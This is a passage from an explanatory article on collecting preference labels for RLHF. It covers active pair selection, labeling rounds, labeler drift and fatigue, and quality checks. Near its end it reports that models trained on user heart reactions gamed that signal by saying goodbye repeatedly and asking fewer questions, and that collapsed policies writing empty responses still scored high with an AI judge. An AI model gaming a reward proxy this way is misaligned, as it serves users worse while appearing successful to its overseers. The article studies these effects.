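2. For every unlabeled pair, calculate the margin of error of the estimated lead, $D(z)$. It is proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $H$ adds up the information from the labeled pairs, so $D(z)$ is small for pairs that resemble many labeled ones.
3. Give each pair the priority $D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|$.
4. Ask for a label on the pair with the highest priority.

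The priority is positive only if the lead could be zero within the margin of error, which means that the reward model may be wrong about which response people prefer. Here is an invented case with four pairs:

| Pair | Estimated lead | Margin of error | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

An algorithm that used only the margin of error would choose pair A, even though its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would choose pair D, which is close to a tie but already well measured. The new rule chooses pair C.

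In theory, the savings can be large. Zhao and Jun analyze $d$ unrelated comparisons in which every true lead is 1 except one, which is a small $\epsilon$. An algorithm that chooses which pairs to label by margin of error alone needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right, because it keeps measuring all the pairs until it resolves the hardest one. Their rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 comparisons with a smallest lead of 0.1 would take 10,000 labels with the first method and 200 with theirs.

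But half of those 200 labels go to a single pair in which people prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. Ranking that pair correctly hardly improves a policy. The rule is designed to produce a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and the paper does not establish how much this helps the policy trained on it.

Their test on human preferences used Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A frozen 2-billion-parameter language model turned the text into numbers, and only the weights $\hat\theta$ changed. The algorithms chose 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the new rule's selections predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on pairs selected at random or by four other methods. They were also better at picking the best of eight responses to new prompts, according to scores from two larger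 reward models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Active selection also helped one of the simulated robots, a four-legged walker. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked better than choosing at random, even though a teacher would call more of the uncertain pairs ties.

### Why batches weaken active learning

Rules like this one work best when each label arrives before the algorithm picks the next pair. But people label in batches, so the algorithm has to choose hundreds or thousands of pairs before it receives any of their labels.

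Suppose the pool contains 50 near-copies of pair C, such as the same question about 50 different cities. Suppose also that the margin of error is $2.4/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels on similar pairs, so pair C's margin of 1.2 corresponds to four earlier labels. If labels arrive one at a time and the estimated lead stays at 0.6, the priority of the remaining copies falls from 0.60 to 0.47 after one label and to 0.25 after four. Pair B, with a priority of 0.30, is then labeled next.

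An algorithm that ranks the pool once and takes the top 50 would choose all 50 copies. About 12 labels would bring the margin down to 0.6 and settle which response people prefer, so the other 38 would add almost nothing. A batch of 5,000 could waste far more labels.

Part of the problem is simple to fix by updating the margin of error after choosing each pair. This doesn't require waiting for labels, because the margin depends mainly on which pairs are in the batch, not on how people judge them. The copies of pair C would then lose priority as the batch filled up. But the estimated lead can change only when the labels come back. If the first few labels showed that pair C's true lead was 2, an algorithm with immediate feedback would move on to other pairs at once, while a batch would already contain the remaining copies.

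Zhao and Jun's results fit this account. D-optimal design, one of the rival methods, picks the pairs that together provide the most varied information, and in this test it did not use the labels. It did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which does use the labels, started slowly but eventually nearly caught up with the new rule.

Another reason uncertainty sampling can concentrate on similar pairs is that it ignores the margin of error. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool with 60 easy pairs that differed from one another and 40 close pairs that were all alike. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the 40 close pairs. After 20,000 labels, it had confidently identified the winner in far fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection.

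Forcing a batch to be varied isn't always worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tried methods that spread each batch of comparisons over different kinds of behavior, with and without also considering uncertainty, but choosing by uncertainty alone worked better. The uncertainty methods chose the most uncertain comparisons from a random sample of clips, so their batches may already have been varied enough.

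### When random choice is hard to beat

The largest recent test of active selection during language-model training found little benefit. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, an algorithm chose which pairs to label, an AI judge labeled them, and the policy trained on the labeled pairs. Each run had two versions with the same prompts, starting model, number of labels and number of updates. They differed only in how they chose the pairs.

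The random version drew pairs from the pool with equal probability. The active version first chose the prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then chose the pairs of responses to those prompts whose implied DPO scores were furthest apart.

The team trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, though not with every judge in every setting. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions only. Each run had 625 updates on batches of 64 pairs and used each pair for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels. The team ran every combination three times. It measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's, and how the policy's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

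The results cover 27 combinations of judge, model and type of prompt:

| Judge | Combinations | Random choice had the higher win rate | Active choice had the higher win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Active selection sometimes did much worse than random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, Qwen3 reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with actively selected ones, and each figure varied by only about a point between runs. With GPT-5 as the judge of general instructions, Qwen2.5 reached 55% with random pairs and 49% with actively selected ones, and the latter was no improvement over the starting model.

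Active selection raised the win rate by more than three points in only five combinations. In all five, the random runs had standard deviations of 20 to 39 points, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points. At least some of the random runs had collapsed. The advantage of active selection in these cases came mostly from avoiding collapse rather than from learning more per label.

Even that benefit was unreliable, since average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. One of those three was Llama with DeBERTa on general instructions, where random selection had worked well.

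The collapses also show why an AI judge's win rate is a weak measure of quality. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. No people judged any of the policies, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred the random or the active versions.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long, 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. This is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers almost instantly. It would matter much less with human labelers, because three minutes of computing costs little compared with a batch of paid judgments.

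### Why the results differ

The two language-model studies tested nearly opposite rules. Zhao and Jun favor pairs with a small estimated lead, while Oh and colleagues chose pairs with a large one. A pair with a large lead can be useful if the label contradicts it. If a policy's implied scores give a response a 95% chance of winning, the DPO loss is only 0.05 when the label agrees but 3.0 when it disagrees, and the larger loss changes the policy a great deal. Choosing large leads therefore works well only if the policy makes many confident mistakes. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, so their poor results are evidence against it more than against active learning in general.

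The pools of candidate pairs also differed. A fixed dataset contains many pairs that are redundant or irrelevant to the policy, which a good selection rule can discard. In online training, every pair comes from the current policy, and Oh and colleagues suggest that this makes random pairs informative enough. If so, fresh responses and active selection are partly substitutes, and a team that labels rarely or works from an old pool would gain more from choosing its pairs carefully. None of these studies varied both at once, so this remains a hypothesis.

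The studies also measured different things. Zhao and Jun tested how well a reward model predicts choices and ranks responses, but did not train a policy. A reward model can get better at judging closely matched responses without changing which responses the policy learns to write.

Active learning requires a sound estimate of the model's uncertainty. Statistical theory provides one when the model is a simple list of weights on fixed features. Lee and colleagues used disagreement among the predictions of three reward models as their measure of uncertainty. A policy trained with DPO has no such estimate, only its own probabilities, which can be high even when it is wrong. Asghari's team also reported a gain from choosing uncertain pairs, but they used a separate reward model built to estimate uncertainty.

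### How many rounds are enough?

A team can spend less time waiting for labels by collecting them in only a few rounds. Statisticians have worked out how much is lost by doing this in a simpler case called the batched bandit problem.

Suppose a company shows one of two answers to each of $T$ users and records whether each user is satisfied. The two satisfaction rates are unknown but fixed, and users respond independently. The company works in $M$ rounds and can look at the results only between them. It shows both answers equally often until one is clearly ahead, and then shows only that one. Its loss is the satisfaction it gives up by showing the worse answer.

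After $t$ users, the company can detect any difference larger than about $1/\sqrt{t}$. If a difference escapes notice at the end of one round, after $t_{k-1}$ users, it must be smaller than $1/\sqrt{t_{k-1}}$. By the end of the next round, after $t_k$ users, it can have cost at most about $t_k/\sqrt{t_{k-1}}$. The first round can cost up to $t_1$. The worst case is mildest when all the rounds can cost the same, which requires

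$$t_k = t_1\sqrt{t_{k-1}}, \qquad t_1 = T^{1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}$$

The worst-case loss is then about $t_1$, leaving out constants and logarithms. Even a company that checked after every user would lose about $\sqrt{T}$, because it could not detect a difference smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$ at all. For a million users, the formula gives these results:

| Rounds | Users seen when each round but the last ends | Worst-case loss |
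|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700; 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 | 1,250 |
| No limit | After every user | 1,000 |

Five well-placed rounds come within 25% of continuous checking, but the spacing matters more than the number of rounds. With three equal rounds, the first would end after 333,000 users and could produce a loss of about 333,000, more than 100 times the loss with three well-placed rounds.

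This spacing is the reverse of front-loading, but it does not transfer directly to paid labeling. The first round is tiny because every user who sees the worse answer counts as a loss. A bad response shown to labelers during training harms nobody else, and the team cares only about the final policy. The bandit problem also has two fixed answers, whereas a language model writes new responses after every round.

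A second result removes the first of these differences. Zhao and Jun analyze an algorithm that labels in rounds and aims only to produce a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair. Their theorem assumes a fixed pool of pairs, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and no exact ties. In each round, the algorithm measures the unresolved pairs twice as precisely as before and drops those with a clear winner. With high probability, it finishes in about $\log_2(4/\Delta)$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the smallest true lead, so six rounds are enough if the smallest lead is 0.1.

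These rounds can also grow quickly. Doubling the precision takes four times as many labels per pair, although fewer pairs remain. If each round were four times as large as the one before, the last of six would use 75% of the labels. The statistics behind the guarantee also assume that earlier answers did not influence the choice of pairs, so the algorithm has to label all the pairs from its main rounds a second time at the end. In their experiments, the researchers skipped this step and used the labels they already had.

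The theorem supports saving labels for close calls, but its pool never changes. Xiong and colleagues treat the case in which each round produces a new policy and new responses. They too assume Bradley–Terry labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and they assume that developers can find the best policy for any reward model exactly. In each round, one response comes from the current best policy and the other from a policy chosen to be as informative as possible. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable KL-penalized reward, their method needs

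$$m = \frac{d}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2} \ \text{labels per round, for about}\ d\log d\ \text{rounds}$$

The constant $\gamma$ is smaller when people's choices can be very one-sided, because such choices reveal little about the size of the lead.

The target error $\epsilon$ affects only the size of each round, so halving it requires four times as many labels per round but no additional rounds. The number of rounds depends on $d$, the number of separate things the reward model has to learn, because each round can reveal a kind of response that the reward model has not yet learned to score.

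The condition behind $d\log d$ gives about 36 rounds with 10 features and about 9,000 with 1,000 features. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, ignoring constants, so they don't show that a project needs thousands of rounds. But they also don't support the idea that five or six rounds are nearly as good as continuous labeling for a language model. The bandit result is so favorable because the company has only one thing to learn.

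A large and varied first batch can make exploration less important. In another version of the theorem, if the offline labels cover the difference between the best policy and a reference policy reasonably well, the second response in each later pair can come from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues assume that the offline set is about as large as all the later rounds combined, and they point to Llama 2, for which Meta combined 1.5 million public comparisons with 1.4 million of its own. The result is a theoretical argument for spending about half the labels at the start, provided they are varied.

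All the rounds in these theorems are the same size, so the theorems don't show whether later rounds should be larger. Developers also can't follow the method exactly, because no formula gives the uncertainty of a large neural network. Xiong and colleagues suggest practical substitutes, such as pairing an ordinary response with the best of several, or using policies from different points in training.

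*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* extends the result to preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, including circular ones in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The number of rounds again depends on the complexity of the preference model, measured by how surprising new responses can be after training on the old ones. The total surprise over all rounds is limited, so if there are at least twice as many rounds as that limit, the average surprise per round is at most one half, and at least one round must be that low.

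The guarantee applies to the policy from that round, which may not be the last one. Both papers therefore have developers use a separate validation set to choose among the policies from all rounds. If people have to label that set too, part of the label budget must go to testing policies instead of training them.

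## Do labelers judge differently from one round to the next?

Labelers' standards may change in the months between the first round and the fifth, but calculations about how to spend a label budget treat labels from the two rounds as interchangeable. If standards do change, a reward model trained on labels from every round averages several standards, and a team comparing two rounds can mistake a change in its labelers for a change in what people want.

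Labels can change between rounds for several reasons. Labelers get tired during a session and recover afterward. Over weeks of similar work, they form habits, such as checking one easy feature instead of reading the whole response. Developers revise the instructions, and labeling companies add or replace staff. Even if the labelers stayed the same, the labels would change as the model improves, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

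The labeling schedule can affect labelers' judgments in four ways. Large batches with short deadlines encourage long sessions. Projects that last for months give labelers time to form habits. Long gaps between rounds make staff turnover more likely, and each new version of the policy changes what labelers have to compare.

### Harder comparisons

In 2023, Meta published detailed data on how comparisons became harder for Llama 2's labelers. The fourteen weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last seven contained 80% of the 1.4 million total. For each comparison, labelers marked the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Over the fourteen batches, the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributed this to improvements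 in its models, which meant labelers were increasingly choosing between two equally good responses.

That is probably part of the reason, but other things changed too. Meta asked labelers to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens. The batches grew both because Meta kept adding labelers and because the existing ones got faster. New or tired labelers may mark "unsure" more readily. The batch statistics can't separate these causes, because each batch combined new prompts, new responses and a somewhat different group of labelers.

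Close comparisons are harder to judge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler is expected to choose the better response 88% of the time if it is truly 2 points better, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.2 points better. The next column of the table gives the chance that a majority of three labelers chooses the better response, and the last column gives the number of labels needed to raise that chance to 95%.

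| True gap | One label is right | Majority of three is right | Labels needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% | About 270 |

No team would collect 270 labels on one pair. A reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs, and choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm. The greater danger is that a small bias can outweigh a small difference in quality. Suppose labelers come to like a confident tone, which adds 0.3 points to the worse response in each pair. They would still choose the better response 85% of the time if it were truly 2 points better, but only 47.5% of the time if it were 0.2 points better. In the second case, most labels would be for the worse response, and collecting more would only make the wrong result look more certain. Late rounds have the most close comparisons, so they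 are the most vulnerable to fatigue, habits and staff changes.

A reward model can also appear to get worse when the responses being compared are closer in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labelers on 81% of the "significantly better" comparisons in its helpfulness test set, 68% of the "better" ones, 61% of the "slightly better" ones and 55% of the "negligibly better" ones. If all four ratings were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 66%. If they made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the comparisons, respectively, its accuracy would be 62%, even though neither the reward model nor the labelers had changed. A team that tracks accuracy from round to round can avoid this problem by comparing only pairs with the same rating, such as "significantly better".

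### Fatigue and habits

To study changes in the labelers themselves, researchers need a task that doesn't get harder. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analyzed one in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, starting with a practice set of 65 and continuing with seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label. No model was changing during the labeling, and agreement hardly depended on tweet length, so harder material is an unlikely cause of any decline.

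Agreement nevertheless fell steeply, from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 100 is perfect. This means that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the beginning and about 70% at the end. The largest drop, from 82 to 64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall figure of 76 still counted as "excellent" by the usual convention, so a team that checked only that figure would have missed the decline.

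The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in the practice set to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The growth was clearest for two of the three students. The researchers call this "autopilot" labeling, but careful labelers would produce runs too. The final dataset was about 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, and tweets with that mix in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6. A few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for much of the increase.

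Working faster did not seem to cause the drop in agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that speedup came before agreement fell, and the students spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 65 when more than a day passed between the first and last labels. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time share similar energy levels and interpretations. This effect is hard to separate from batch order, because the students typically finished a tweet within a day of one another in the first two batches and took more than 20 days on average in the last. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who labeled the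 same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking.

Exams could also explain the inconsistency. The fifth batch coincided with the end of an academic quarter, with its tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for final exams. The study shows that a small group's labels can become much less consistent within about two months, but not whether habit, fatigue or outside pressure was responsible. It also covers only three people's sentiment labels, so its findings may not apply to choosing between two long chatbot responses, which is a different task.

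Much larger studies of simpler tasks found almost no decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed thousands of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for three to nine months. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and others checked those answers. These are the results for people who completed at least 100 tasks:

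| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers also became about 25% faster at checking answers. The researchers had expected fatigue to reduce quality. They suggest that it did not because these workers could stop whenever they felt tired.

The tasks had answers that other people could check, which is usually not true of preference labels. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a majority of other workers, so it could not reveal a habit that everyone acquired. The workers already had approval ratings of at least 95%, and those who grew bored early never reached 100 tasks.

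The workers did change in one way that resembles the habits developers worry about. Their writing became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions settled into phrases that were correct for almost any picture. These workers remained accurate, but their work became less useful. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have taken a similar shortcut when they preferred copied sentences, which are nearly always accurate. A test of accuracy would not detect either habit.

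Neither study tracked the quality of people's work through a single session, so they provide little evidence about short-term fatigue. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) develops a system that assigns labeling tasks based partly on labelers' mood and fatigue. It was tested on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and predicting wine quality, but fatigue was assumed to worsen performance by 2% or 4%, so the results don't show how much it really affects labelers.

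### New people and new instructions

Changes in staff can affect labels more suddenly than changes in labelers' habits. While preparing Llama 2, Meta found that human-written demonstrations of good responses led to markedly different model performance depending on which labeling company supplied them. Meta's finding didn't involve comparisons between responses, but the people who give preference labels also differ in training and background. In Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds, the pool of labelers changed along with the policy.

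The average label can shift even with a large workforce, because a few people often do most of the work. In Hata and colleagues' datasets, the most active 20% of workers completed about 90% of the tasks. If preference labeling is similar, losing a few of the most active labelers between rounds could noticeably change the labels.

People who share an employer, a manager or a set of instructions may also make similar judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how much this could matter. If labelers work in groups of $n$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the judgments within a group are, then $N$ labelers provide only as much information as

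$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 labelers in groups of 200 and $\rho = 0.1$, the result is about 48. If each labeler judges one comparison and the true preference is evenly split, chance alone would typically move the result by about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent labelers. Two rounds labeled by different groups could then easily differ by 10 points although nobody had changed their mind. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for preference labeling, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

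Quality control can also change during a project. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, Scale AI improved its quality control as it went along, sometimes after checking labels against a few from the researchers. Such changes probably improve the labels, but they also make later batches harder to compare with earlier ones. If a team revises its instructions at the same time as it updates the policy, it can't tell which of the two changed the labels.

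### How drift enters the reward model

Comparisons protect the reward model from uniform shifts in a labeler's standards. In Ziegler and colleagues' early trials, 1-to-10 ratings tended to drift because labelers adjusted to the changing policy. An answer that earned an 8 early in training might earn a 6 once labelers were used to better ones. If a labeler takes two points off every response, the comparison between any two stays the same because it depends only on the difference between their scores.

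Comparisons can still drift if labelers change what they value. If they become less patient with long answers, for instance, long answers will score lower relative to short ones. Ratings of how much better one response is than another may also drift, as absolute scores can, because labelers can change what they mean by "significantly better". Meta used these ratings to train its reward model to separate the scores of two responses by a larger margin when labelers rated the difference as larger, so a change in how labelers used the scale could have affected the scores. Using the ratings improved the reward model's accuracy by only about half a point.

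Carelessness and a shared change of taste affect the reward model differently. Suppose labelers read carefully 80% of the time and guess the other 20%. A response that is 2 points better would win 80% of comparisons instead of 88%, so the reward model would estimate a lead of about 1.4. The better response would still score higher, but people would appear to care less about the difference than they do. If careless labeling increased between rounds, a team could easily mistake it for a weakening of preferences.

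A shared change of taste can alter which response scores higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the effect with a simple formula. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability that labelers prefer one response to another, $f$ the share of labels given under changed conditions, and $\delta$ the change in the probability under those conditions. The average becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, and only makes the estimate of 53% more precise. The reward model then learns a lead of

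$$\log\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

Optimization enlarges this small difference. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a lead of 0.12 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the favored response by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If the starting policy was equally likely to write either response, the trained policy would write the favored one in 77% of the cases where it wrote one of the two.

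The formula shows what would happen if labelers' preferences shifted in this way, but the researchers collected no data from preference labelers to check whether they do, and chose the values of $f$ and $\delta$ as illustrations. They hypothesize that labelers under prolonged stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The support for this comes mainly from reports of psychological strain among content moderators and from general research on how feelings influence judgment.

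They also propose a pilot that would give 200 prompts, many of them about grief, loneliness or other distress, to versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from three stages of its training and measure the style of the responses. The pilot could show whether their measures detect the predicted style, but they acknowledge that it couldn't show that stressed labelers caused it. That would require records of individual labelers over time or a controlled experiment. They say it would count against the idea if labels stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and any changes to the instructions.

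Drift is hard to notice because a reward model receives only the prompt, the two responses and the choice, not when or under what conditions the label was given. Suppose a policy's answers grow longer from round to round while its labelers grow less patient. Most labels on long answers would then come from impatient people, and the reward model would learn to penalize length in general. The usual test, which checks the reward model against held-out labels, can't reveal the mistake. Those labels come from the same labelers in the same rounds, so a reward model that had learned their impatience would score well.

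### Asking the same questions again

A team can check whether the labelers or the responses have changed by having labelers judge the same set of old comparisons, called anchor items, in every round. Suppose detailed answers beat plain ones 60% of the time in the first round and 55% in the fourth. If the fourth-round labelers still choose the detailed answer in 60% of the anchor items, their standard has probably stayed the same and the responses have changed. If they choose it in only 55%, their standard has changed.

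Anchors alone can't show whether only the labelers' preferences have changed or people's preferences in general have. To find out, the team also needs a group who have never worked on the project. If newcomers from the same population as the original labelers choose the detailed answer 60% of the time and the project's labelers choose it 55% of the time, the change is probably due to the work or its instructions. If both groups choose it 55% of the time, people's preferences in general may have changed.

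Hata and colleagues ran a check like this on factual labels, sending 15,000 image descriptions and answers to new workers six months after the originals. The new majority verdict matched the old one 99.3% of the time, so a labeling process can stay stable when the workers change, at least when the questions have clear answers. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend relabeling a small fixed set at the start of each batch, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests similar calibration tasks and periodic audits, but neither tests whether these measures work.

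A team with a small set of anchors will detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 1,500 independent anchor labels in each round. Detecting the shift from 50% to 53%, which could more than triple a response's odds after optimization, would take about 4,300. Fewer are enough if the same people judge the anchors each time and rarely change their answers. Even so, ruling out small changes this way would use too many of the labels in a project that collects 5,000 per round, though it would be feasible with batches as large as Llama 2's later ones.

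Repeating a question within a round instead tests whether the labeler is paying attention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with having an expert check the labels. In its model, a labeler gives a careful judgment with probability $\eta$ and guesses otherwise. The chance of agreeing with the expert is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 c\eta$, where $c$ is close to 1 if nearly everyone prefers the same response and close to 0 if people are evenly divided. The chance of giving the same answer twice is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-\delta)\eta$, where $\delta$ is now the probability that even a careful labeler guesses the second time. The table compares two labelers, assuming that $\delta$ is 0.1 and that the expert's preferences match everyone else's.

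| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an expert, gap of 2 | 79% | 73% |
| Agreement with an expert, gap of 0.2 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Same answer to a repeated question | 95% | 86% |

On close comparisons, an expert could hardly tell the two labelers apart. The team estimated how many labels a check would need on four real preference datasets. On three of them, where many comparisons were close, even a checker who knew exactly how people's preferences were divided would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per labeler to reach a reliable verdict. For someone who gives 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting a few hundred of them.

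Repeated questions work better in this model because it assumes that careful people usually give the same answer twice, even when others would disagree with them. If one person's choices on close pairs vary as much as the choices of different people do, the advantage disappears. The comparison used assumed values of $\delta$ and did not measure how consistent real labelers are. A labeler who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on repeated questions. Repeats within a round can detect guessing, but a changing standard shows up only when answers are compared across rounds.

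### Hidden test questions

Teams can also mix in comparisons with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these test questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. Its method uses a reward model to select the comparisons it is most confident about, which human experts can then review. In the most confident tenth of comparisons, the reward model agreed with people more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets.

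The team tried this with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Some test questions were ordinary comparisons with a clear answer, while others gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. People who passed the tests were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than people who failed, and the gap was larger for the ordinary-looking tests. The experiment supports making test questions look like ordinary comparisons, but it didn't follow labelers from round to round.

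Test questions have to change with the policy, or labelers may learn to recognize them, as they could have in Ziegler and colleagues' continuous runs. New questions require extra labels, because Scale AI needed several trusted labelers to agree on each answer. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a short project can easily use more labels to find good labelers than to train the model. A team that keeps the same labelers for several rounds doesn't have to repeat that search each time.

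Tests with obvious answers show whether labelers are paying attention, but reveal little about how they judge answers of similar quality. If a reward model selects the test comparisons, they may also reflect its mistakes. For example, if the model confidently overrates flattering answers and no expert removes those comparisons, labelers who notice the problem will fail the test.

Hata and colleagues found that accuracy requirements may affect who does the work more than how well people do it. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to tasks that required 70% or 96% accuracy on hidden checks, and showed some of them their current score. The stricter requirement had no significant effect on accuracy, which averaged 93–95% in every group. But among the 267 workers who could see that they had to reach 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Much of the workforce could therefore change after a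 strict test between rounds, which would add another difference between the batches.

Early screening seems efficient for factual work. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, about half the error of assuming that every worker had average accuracy. Hata and colleagues concluded that reliable workers need fewer checks later. Reducing checks is riskier in preference labeling, where the responses change between rounds and a labeler who caught the first policy's mistakes may miss those of the fourth.

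### Rest and rotation

Rest and rotation have the least direct evidence behind them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest taking a break or discussing the guidelines when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. They also recommend that everyone finish a batch within 48 hours, which would bring their labels closer together in time. They tested neither idea, and a tight deadline could make fatigue worse. The 1.8 limit could also cause false alarms, because a batch of mostly neutral tweets would exceed it even if the students labeled carefully.

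Letting people choose their own breaks may not be enough. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how long they needed to rest and performed worse after a break. They also cite evidence that motivation influences fatigue more than total working time, so the same hours could affect two labelers very differently.

Rotating labelers between tasks might prevent habits from forming, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the possibility that people who move from reviewing disturbing content to comparing chatbot responses may carry the strain with them. Bringing in new labelers avoids old habits but changes the workforce. If a team replaces everyone at once, it can't separate the effect of the new labelers from that of the new policy. Replacing a third of them each round would leave enough experienced labelers to judge the same anchors as the newcomers, so the team could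 measure the difference between the two groups before combining their labels.

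## What changes when feedback arrives continuously from users?

Hired labelers can rarely keep up with a model that changes several times a day. Developers who want feedback at that speed usually take it from people already using the product, so a faster schedule also changes who gives the feedback. Users follow no labeling instructions, and nobody checks their accuracy with hidden test questions. They choose which responses to rate and leave most unrated.

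Unlike comparisons, user ratings are also vulnerable to uniform shifts in standards. Users give a thumbs-up to a single response, so their ratings can drift as they get used to better answers, just as the 1-to-10 scores drifted in Ziegler and colleagues' early trials.

### What users' reactions reward

Developers collect ratings, such as thumbs and emoji, and infer approval from behavior, such as whether a user keeps chatting or accepts a suggested line of code. Each signal only approximates quality. Continued chatting rewards responses that keep people talking. Acceptance rewards code that looks right at a glance. If developers instead track which edits survive, they reward code that still seems right later.

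In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant on Love reactions, heart emojis that users gave to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The team trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of them with a heart, to predict which ones had received it. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, so the reward model could not distinguish responses that users disliked from responses they had not reacted to.

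The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from hired labelers. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly chosen users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
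|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million responses. It came partly from a more cheerful tone and partly from saying goodbye. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The two optimized models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

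The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, unlike the reward models in the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. But hearts are an imperfect measure of a good response, so collecting newer ones would probably have reinforced the goodbyes.

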